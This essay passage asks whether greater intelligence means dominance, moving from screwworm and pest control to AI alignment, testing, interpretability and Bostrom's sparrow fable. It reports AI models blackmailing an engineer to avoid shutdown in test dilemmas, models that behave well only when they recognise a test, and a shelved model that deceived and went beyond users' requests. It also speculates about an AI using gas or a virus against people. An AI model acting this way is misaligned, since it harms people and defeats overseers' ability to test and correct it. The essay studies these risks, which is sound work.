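The New World screwworm is a fly whose larvae eat the flesh of living animals. Most females mate only once, so a female that mates with a sterile male will have no offspring. Edward Knipling, an American government entomologist, realized that this made the species vulnerable. People can therefore breed the flies in huge numbers in factories, sterilize them with radiation and release them from aircraft.

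Suppose a region has *N* wild males and as many females, and workers release *S* sterile males in each generation. If females choose at random, a fraction *N*/(*N* + *S*) of them mate with a fertile male. If the population would otherwise grow fivefold, the next generation has

5*N* × *N*/(*N* + *S*)

flies of each sex. The table starts with a million and compares two sizes of release.

| Generation | Wild females, 9 million sterile males released | Wild females, 3 million sterile males released |
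|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 500,000 | 1,250,000 |
| 2 | 131,579 | 1,838,235 |
| 3 | 9,480 | 3,492,088 |
| 4 | 50 | 9,391,955 |
| 5 | 0 | 35,591,165 |

The larger release works faster each time, because the same number of sterile males competes with fewer wild ones. The smaller release only slows the population's growth. In this model, a programme needs more than four sterile males for every wild one at the start to succeed, so releasing too few flies can make it fail completely.

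The method worked so well that the United States was considered free of screwworm from 1966 (Gibbs, 2026, *Flesh-eating screwworm cases surge across U.S. southwest*). The country and its partners then pushed the fly south through Mexico and Central America. They kept it out by continually releasing sterile flies in eastern Panama.

In 2023 the barrier failed, and Panama and Costa Rica identified a new outbreak. The fly spread through the rest of Central America and into Mexico, and by October 2026 those countries had reported more than 209,400 cases in animals and 2,850 in people. Officials confirmed the first case of the current U.S. outbreak on 3 June 2026. One of the early cases was a three-week-old calf in Texas, according to CIDRAP's *Texas reports New World screwworm in 3-week-old calf*.

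The United States had counted 116 animals infested with New World screwworm by 6 November, and 64 of those cases were less than a month old. Kite (2026), in *USDA reports sharp spike in New World screwworm infestations*, reported that within another week the total had reached 128 across Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. Scott (2026), in *More New World screwworm cases are detected*, reported that cases rose throughout November and that officials restricted the movement of livestock.

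Davies (2026) reports in *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest* that a shortage of sterile flies is now hampering the response. A Mexican factory that once made up to 500 million a week had closed in the early 2010s, when there seemed to be little need for it. The remaining plant in Panama could make only about 100 million when the outbreak began. The shortage arose because people had stopped paying for most of the capacity to fight the fly, not because it had become cleverer or they had forgotten how to beat it.

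### Why some species are hard to control

Fast breeding may be the most important protection. Killing 90 per cent of a population achieves little if the survivors soon restore its numbers. The table shows how long that would take if each population grew steadily at the rate given. The rate for rats is a rough figure for good conditions. The gorilla rate comes from the habituated groups in the Virungas, and the human rate is the global peak, reached in the 1960s.

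| Population | Growth rate | Time to recover from losing 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* bacteria in a laboratory | Doubles every 20 minutes | 66 minutes |
| Brown rats | Doubles every 2 months | 7 months |
| Habituated mountain gorillas | 4.1 per cent a year | 57 years |
| Humans | 2.1 per cent a year | 111 years |

Large numbers and short generations also allow rapid evolution, through which bacteria can become resistant to a drug without understanding how it works. Suppose an infection contains a billion bacteria and one in 10 million has a mutation that protects it from a drug. The drug kills all but 100. If the survivors double every half-hour and nothing else stops them, there will be a billion again within 12 hours, nearly all of them resistant.

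Between 2018 and 2023, antibiotic resistance rose in more than 40 per cent of the combinations of bacteria and antibiotics that WHO monitors, according to pharmaphorum's *WHO sounds alarm over rising tide of antibiotic resistance*. Mosquitoes in 48 countries have evolved resistance to the main insecticides used on bed nets.

Small animals need little food and can hide almost anywhere. Rats and many microbes also live in or near people, so the most thorough ways of killing them would kill people too. Poison gas, for example, would kill the rats in a block of flats, but the residents would have to leave first.

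Large animals that breed slowly have none of these protections. Hunters can easily find elephants, and they don't need to kill many each year to outpace births. The effect is visible in the 2023 estimate by Lior Greenspoon and colleagues of the total weight of the world's mammals.

| Group | Total weight (million tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Livestock and other domestic mammals | 630 |
| Humans | 390 |
| Wild sea mammals | 40 |
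| Wild land mammals | 20 |

All wild land mammals together weigh about a twentieth as much as humans. Bacteria contain more than 1,000 times as much carbon as humans do, according to a 2018 estimate by Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo. But most bacteria live deep underground, where nobody is trying to kill them, so their abundance doesn't measure how successfully they resist humans. Many ants also survive because they live where there is nothing people want.

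### Humans compared with rats and gorillas

Humans resemble rats in some of these ways. There are about 8 billion people, they live on every continent, and they can eat almost anything. A weapon that killed all but one person in 10 million would still leave 800 survivors.

But those 800 people would need nearly eight centuries to become 8 billion again, even at the fastest rate the world's population has ever grown. Much like gorillas, humans are large, usually have one child at a time and take well over a decade to mature. They need a lot of food and are easy to find. They also evolve far too slowly to become resistant to a new weapon, but unlike rabbits, they can change their behaviour within days. Whether that would be quick enough depends on how fast an AI could change its methods.

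Living close to people protects rats from many poisons, because people and their pets share a rat's basic biology and could be poisoned too. People might not get the same protection from living close to an AI. A machine has no lungs or blood, so an AI could use a gas or a virus against people without endangering itself. An AI that depended on human technicians would still have a reason to keep them alive, much as people have a reason to spare the bacteria that help them digest food.

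### Limited ability or limited effort

The survival of pests might mean that intelligence gives only limited control, as Carlsmith suspects, or that humans have rarely tried hard to eliminate them.

Campaigns to eradicate diseases offer evidence that human dominance has limits. WHO set out to eradicate malaria in 1955, mainly with the insecticide DDT and the drug chloroquine. The campaign freed many countries from the disease, but mosquitoes evolved resistance to DDT and the parasites to chloroquine. Money also ran short, and in 1969 WHO gave up on eradicating malaria worldwide in the near future. In 1988, governments set out to eradicate polio by 2000, but the wild virus was still infecting children in Afghanistan and Pakistan in 2025.

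*Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), from Yudkowsky's institute MIRI, argues that repeated encounters favour the more intelligent and adaptive side. People once fought rats with clubs and cats, and now have traps, poison and birth control. Campaigns to clear rats from islands support this argument. In the early 1960s New Zealanders cleared islands of a few hectares, and by 2018 a British charity had cleared South Georgia, where rats had occupied more than 1,000 square kilometres.

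MIRI also expects genetic engineering to make it possible to wipe out mosquitoes. An ordinary gene passes to half an animal's offspring, but a *gene drive* copies itself so that nearly all of them inherit it. If the drive makes up 1 per cent of the copies of a gene, mating is random and carriers breed normally, its share after *n* generations is

1 − 0.99^(2^*n*).

That is 47 per cent after six generations and 72 per cent after seven. In 2018 researchers at Imperial College London used a gene drive that makes females sterile to wipe out caged populations of malaria mosquitoes within 11 generations. Wild mosquitoes could evolve resistance to such a drive, and governments have to agree to its release. In August 2025 Burkina Faso halted a project that was working towards one.

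Spending also suggests a lack of effort. The world spent $3.9 billion on malaria in 2024, less than half of the $9.3 billion target for 2025. Americans spend about $150 billion a year on their pets. Where people have made an effort against malaria, they have still achieved a lot. In countries around the Mekong River, cases have fallen by nearly 90 per cent despite drug resistance, according to WHO's *World Malaria Day 2026* (2026). Worldwide, WHO's *World Malaria Report 2025* (2025) credits malaria programmes and other improvements with preventing 14 million deaths since 2000.

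Even with resistant bacteria, better use of existing knowledge could save more lives than new discoveries. Naghavi and colleagues forecast that better care and wider access to antibiotics could prevent 92 million deaths between 2025 and 2050, while new drugs against one major group of resistant bacteria would prevent about 11 million. Governments adopted a plan against resistance in 2015 but funded it unevenly. They adopted an updated plan in May 2026, according to WHO's *The World Health Assembly adopts updated Global Action Plan on Antimicrobial Resistance* (2026).

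Much of the harm therefore continues because people have put too little effort into stopping it, though some of these species evolve so quickly that they would be hard to defeat however much people spent. Like the leopards that chimpanzees cannot control, these species are counterexamples to the simple rule that the more intelligent species always dominates. MIRI is right that human control has grown quickly, but it grew through accumulated knowledge rather than better brains. That growth supports MIRI's conclusion only if an AI could add to that knowledge much faster than people do.

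Relying on an AI to make the same mistakes would also be risky for humans. People let the screwworm return because the benefits of stopping it seemed remote and many governments had to keep paying. An AI that pursued one goal for decades might not cut the budget when the danger seemed to have passed.

### Doing harm without having control

A species can do a great deal of harm without any control over its own future. In the 1880s, mosquitoes helped to defeat a French company's attempt to dig a canal across Panama, one of the largest engineering projects of the century. About 20,000 workers died, most of them from malaria and yellow fever, which mosquitoes spread. When the Americans took over in 1904, they drained pools, spread oil on standing water and screened windows, and they finished the canal ten years later. The mosquitoes could not use the damage they had done to get better treatment.

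Unlike mosquitoes, people could bargain with an AI by threatening to harm it. But the ability to harm a stronger party doesn't by itself give a weaker one any influence over what happens next. The smallpox virus killed hundreds of millions of people and is now known to exist only in two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia. Governments have argued for decades about whether to destroy the remaining samples.

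## A fable of sparrows and an owl: whether making the stronger party gives control over it

Unlike gorillas, rats and mosquitoes, which had no part in producing humans, people are building AI and can try to decide what it will be like. Bostrom opens *Superintelligence* with a fable about sparrows in a similar position.

### The unfinished fable

Some sparrows, tired after days of building nests, imagine how easy life would be with an owl to help them, look after the old and the young, and watch out for the cat. An elder called Pastus proposes sending scouts to find an owl's egg or an abandoned owlet. Only a one-eyed worrier called Scronkfinkle objects, because he thinks the flock should learn to tame owls before bringing one home. Pastus replies that taming an owl sounds very hard and that finding an egg will be hard enough, so they should start with that.

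The flock flies off to search. Two or three sparrows stay behind to work out how to tame an owl, and soon find it as hard as Pastus said, especially with no owl to practise on. Bostrom leaves the story unfinished and dedicates the book to Scronkfinkle and his followers.

The fable is a warning against raising an owl before learning to tame one, and it doesn't imply that taming is impossible. It fits AI better than the comparison with apes does, because the sparrows can choose whether to raise an owl. But Bostrom's choice of an owl makes the danger look more certain than it is. An owl hatches with the instinct to eat small birds, whereas any goals an AI has come from its training.

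AI developers can also practise on each generation of models, which is strong enough to misbehave in interesting ways but too weak to take over. An owlet would have given the sparrows similar practice, though they would still have had to wonder whether what they learned from it would hold for a grown owl.

### What makers can do

Russell and Carlsmith point out that the apes' ancestors did not set out to produce humans. If they had, and had held the powers of an AI company, they could have chosen which behaviour to encourage in early humans, put copies of the same human through thousands of trials and looked inside its brain. If they disliked the results, they could have kept humans in an enclosure or got rid of them.

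Copies make testing much more informative. A developer can tempt the same model 3,000 times and wipe its memory after each attempt, which an employer can't do with a job applicant. If the model never misbehaves in these trials, its failure rate in such situations is probably below one in 1,000, because a model that failed that often would pass all 3,000 trials only about 5 per cent of the time. But the trials would almost certainly miss a failure rate of one in a million, which would still mean about 1,000 failures in a billion uses.

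These figures assume that the model behaves in tests as it would elsewhere. Suppose one new model in five has goals its makers would reject, and all the others pass the tests. If the tests catch 90 per cent of the bad models, only about 2 per cent of the models that pass are bad. But if bad models usually recognize a test and behave well in it, the tests might catch only 10 per cent of them. Then about 18 per cent of the models that pass are bad, barely less than the 20 per cent before testing.

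Researchers might be able to tell that a model was pretending by looking inside it, but they can't yet do this reliably. According to Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, nobody really knows how large language models work internally. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full account of the mechanisms. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now gives more attention to work that could help with safety within 18 months, such as tracing why a model misbehaved. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar change by Google DeepMind's team.

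Partial knowledge can be enough for some purposes. A doctor, for example, can find a tumour without understanding everything about the body. But one of the easier ways to monitor models, reading the reasoning that many of them write out before they answer, may be getting less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

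### Why training is not design

A clock's designer decides what each wheel is for, but AI developers, as Ngo noted, don't design most of what goes on inside a model. Training rewards behaviour, and different motives can lead to the same behaviour.

Suppose developers train an AI bookkeeper by rewarding it whenever auditors approve its accounts. It might learn to aim for accurate accounts or for the auditors' approval. It might even have some unrelated goal and satisfy the auditors only so that they leave it alone. As long as the auditors catch every error, a bookkeeper with any of these goals would produce the same accounts and earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't favour the goal of accuracy. The three goals lead to different behaviour only when an error would go unnoticed.

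*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) shows that two models can go through identical alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its makers want, and end up with different values. Before that training, the models were trained on artificial documents about different "model specs", which are statements of how a model should behave. The result suggests that rewarding good behaviour will not by itself settle a model's motives. But training on such documents also gives developers another way to influence those motives, and Li and colleagues used it to reduce misbehaviour substantially.

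Natural selection is the best-known example of a process that rewarded one thing and produced a desire for another. It favoured human ancestors who left more descendants, yet many of those descendants use contraception. Carlsmith calls comparisons between evolution and AI training "somewhat sobering", and leaves open whether developers' control will be enough to get the results people want. Unlike evolution, developers can notice when a model has learned the wrong thing and change the training.

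### Shaping Claude

In 2025 Anthropic reported that AI models from several companies sometimes did seriously harmful things in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's attempts to train this behaviour out of its Claude models. Its main tests gave a model a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22 per cent of the time.

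The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing very similar temptations, but the rate fell only to 15 per cent. They then used examples in which the AI also explained its choice in terms of its values, and the rate fell to about 3 per cent. With nearly three times as much of this material, the rate fell to about 1 per cent.

A quite different set of examples, in which a person faced the ethical dilemma and the AI only gave advice, worked equally well with one twenty-eighth as much text. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote the answers to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why), the rate rose back to 19 per cent.

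The advice result is more encouraging because the model applied what it had learned to situations unlike those in its training. Training directly on the temptations was less successful than the test scores suggested. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained this way.

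Kutasov and colleagues think the original misbehaviour came largely from gaps in safety training, where the model fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous machines. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. In further experiments, improvements from such documents lasted through later training by reward.

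These are impressive results, but most of the experiments used small or mid-sized models, and the researchers call the alignment of superintelligent AI "still an unsolved problem". Nearly seven months later, Lindsey was less hopeful about alignment training at the same company. He said that it often carries over poorly to new situations, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also mentioned that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Both accounts can be true, because some methods can carry over well even if most don't. But developers need to know in advance which methods will work on a much more capable model.

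Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, takes a similar view. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), he writes that most current language models are "pretty well aligned". If he had to choose, he would probably pick the values Claude 3 Opus would reach after ideal reflection over those an average person would reach. But he is very worried about future models.

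### Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra

Developers can also withhold a model that turns out badly. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The company had planned to launch the model in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking with them. In tests, it was worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorized task and reporting its actions accurately, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*.

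No ape ever had this power over humans, and OpenAI used it at some commercial cost. But the episode also shows the limits of training, because OpenAI had good reason to want an honest model and still produced one that was less honest than the last. OpenAI found out because the model misbehaved where testers could see it, and a model that was better at deception might have passed.

Cancelling a release also doesn't delete the model or prevent the company from using it internally. Jain acknowledged that development inside the company has to be safe too. Jackson (2026) praises the decision in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. His worry seems justified, because a company under more financial pressure might have set a lower standard, and the public would have had little say.

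### Breeding as a model for making AI

Breeding animals is the closest people have come to shaping another creature's motives. Dogs are the most successful example, but nobody recorded how their domestication began. We know much more about the silver foxes that Dmitri Belyaev and Lyudmila Trut began breeding in Siberia in 1959. In each generation, they bred only the foxes that reacted most calmly to people. By the tenth generation, 18 per cent of the pups eagerly sought human contact and behaved much like dogs, and by the twentieth, 35 per cent did.

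Breeders, like AI developers, select behaviour and hope that the cause of the behaviour comes with it. They can estimate how far it will with the formula

*R* = *h*²*S*,

where *S* is how far the chosen parents exceed the average, *h*² is the share of the variation that offspring inherit, and *R* is the improvement in the next generation. Trut put *h*² at about 0.35 for the foxes' reaction to people. If the chosen parents scored 2 points above average for tameness, their pups would therefore score about 0.7 points above it. The rest of the parents' lead came from things like upbringing or a good day, which breeding doesn't pass on. AI developers have no such formula to predict how much of a model's good behaviour in training will carry over to new situations.

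The foxes also show why breeding has been fairly safe. A fox that feared people did not know it was in a breeding programme, so it could not pretend to be friendly to have pups. An AI that understood its training might behave well to avoid being changed. Breeders were also far more intelligent than their animals and could correct mistakes over many generations. As Carlsmith notes, people already create new agents by breeding and genetic engineering, but these agents can't plan or communicate as humans can.

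Taming individual animals has worked less well than breeding. A woman in Connecticut raised a chimpanzee called Travis in her home from infancy, and he learned to dress himself and appeared in television advertisements. In 2009, when he was about 13, he attacked and maimed one of her friends, whom he had known for years. Despite his kind upbringing, he still had the temperament of an adult male chimpanzee.

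Training an AI doesn't quite match either case. Developers have far more influence over a model than Travis's owner had over him, because they start with random numbers instead of an ape's brain. But early training on human writing gives the model tendencies that nobody chose individually, and those can resurface where later training has gaps, as they apparently did in Claude.

### Humans who serve ants

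A superintelligence that obeyed people perfectly might still not give them what they want. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer asks what an AI's makers could usefully tell it to do, leaving aside whether anyone can make it obey. He imagines that ants have somehow made humans serve them, and writes seven short memoirs by such humans.

| Memoir | What the humans do | What happens |
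|---|---|---|
| 1 | Build bridges and kill anteaters, but never study the world | Colonies die of a disease that nobody understands |
| 2 | Farm anteaters for the satisfaction of killing them beside a colony | The farms take up much of the land, and some anteaters eat ants first |
| 3 | Study disease in their spare time, but help only in the old ways | They identify a deadly fungus and colonies still collapse |
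| 4 | Give the ants information and nothing else | They can warn of predators but can't explain infection |
| 5 | Take only actions that ants would recognize | They lead sick ants away but may not use an antifungal |
| 6 | Protect the ants without ever altering an anthill | Humans spread through the galaxy while the ants stay on Earth |
| 7 | Do what a council thinks ants would want if they understood more | Engineers send some ants travelling at nearly the speed of light |

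The ants can only give orders in terms of what they understand. If they allow only familiar actions, they miss out on medicine, but if they allow anything that achieves a goal they can describe, they may get anteater farms, which they could not have foreseen. The council in the last memoir tries to avoid both problems, but its members end up relying on their own ideas about what is good for ants. Conitzer doubts that there is even a fact about what an ant would want if it understood physics, because a creature that understood physics would no longer be much like an ant.

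Conitzer's memoirs are less gloomy than they first appear. He suggests only in the second that the ants would be worse off than without humans. Disease also kills colonies in the first, third, fourth and fifth, but it would presumably have killed them without humans too. Missing the chance of a cure is much less bad than extinction, and people might be happy with an AI that only answered questions. Conitzer accepts that some readers may find a few of the outcomes tolerable, and asks only that they admit what they would be giving up.

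The comparison also depends on a gap in understanding as wide as the one between ants and people. A person can tell an AI to explain the options and wait for permission, which no ant can do with a human. If Hanson is right that humans can understand almost anything important with enough time, that instruction would help them a great deal. Conitzer is sceptical, and notes that physicists still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics after a century. But they can use it to build lasers, so people may be able to make sensible decisions about things they don't fully grasp. They would still depend on the AI to explain the options fairly.

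### The baby and its mother

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, has offered a more hopeful comparison. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said the only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He proposed that developers try to give AI something like maternal instincts, though he didn't know how. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who spoke at the same conference, disagreed with this framing and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency.

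Hinton's example of a mother and her baby disproves the claim that a more intelligent party can never serve a less intelligent one. A crying baby can get its mother out of bed several times a night without offering anything in exchange or being able to carry out a threat. But the mother cares because of millions of years of natural selection, in which infants with attentive parents were more likely to survive. The baby had no part in creating that motive, whereas people would have to create it in an AI themselves.

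A baby's influence is also limited. It can get milk and comfort, but its parents decide where it lives and what medicine it takes. Most people accept this because babies grow up. Adults might not want to be in that position forever, though it would still be far better than that of the ants in the reservoir.

Small birds show how a parental instinct can go wrong. A cuckoo lays her egg in a reed warbler's nest, and the cuckoo chick pushes the warblers' own eggs out. The warblers keep feeding the chick even when it is several times their size, partly because its rapid begging call sounds like a whole brood. Their instinct responds to signs that usually come from their own young, and the cuckoo has evolved to produce those signs. An AI trained to care for people might similarly respond to signs of human contentment, and could prefer something that produced those signs more easily than real people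 do.

### What the first move is worth

In chess, moving first is a small advantage that wouldn't let a beginner beat Stockfish. The makers of an AI have a much bigger advantage, because they can influence what their potential opponent wants. If they succeed, the AI may never oppose them. The comparison with apes therefore fails at its premise about goals, since gorillas had no influence over what humans wanted.

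But the fact that humans make the AI doesn't undermine the analogy's inference from greater intelligence to dominance. If training fails and nobody notices in time, having built the system gives people no further protection. A superintelligence would not have to obey its makers out of gratitude, any more than the owl would have to spare the sparrows that hatched it. I therefore think being the maker gives humans a chance to act first, which is an unusually powerful advantage.

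For that move to be enough, developers would have to aim at goals that remained good in situations they hadn't imagined, which is Conitzer's concern. Training would have to produce those goals, or tests and inspection would have to reveal the failure while people could still correct it. The goals would also have to survive later training and carry over to any successors the AI helped build. Every developer able to build such a system would have to do all this, or be stopped from releasing one that fell short.

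The hardest part may be that nobody can safely test the most important case, in which an AI could succeed in going rogue. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) calls such situations "dangerous inputs" and distinguishes them from safe ones, in which the AI could not succeed. His plan is to make the AI follow instructions in the safe situations and make sure that it isn't merely pretending. Researchers would then study how its behaviour carries over from one safe situation to another, until they could justifiably expect it to follow instructions in the dangerous ones too. There, they would give it instructions that ruled out going rogue.

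That seems a sensible plan, and the experiments on Claude are early examples of the research it needs. They also show that much work remains, since a model trained against one kind of temptation still misbehaved when faced with others. Developers could discover that failure and try again because the model was too weak to stop them. With a superintelligence, they might not get a second attempt, so they would need good reason to trust the training before building one. Scronkfinkle was asking for that kind of assurance, and people, unlike the apes' ancestors, can still decide to wait until they have it.
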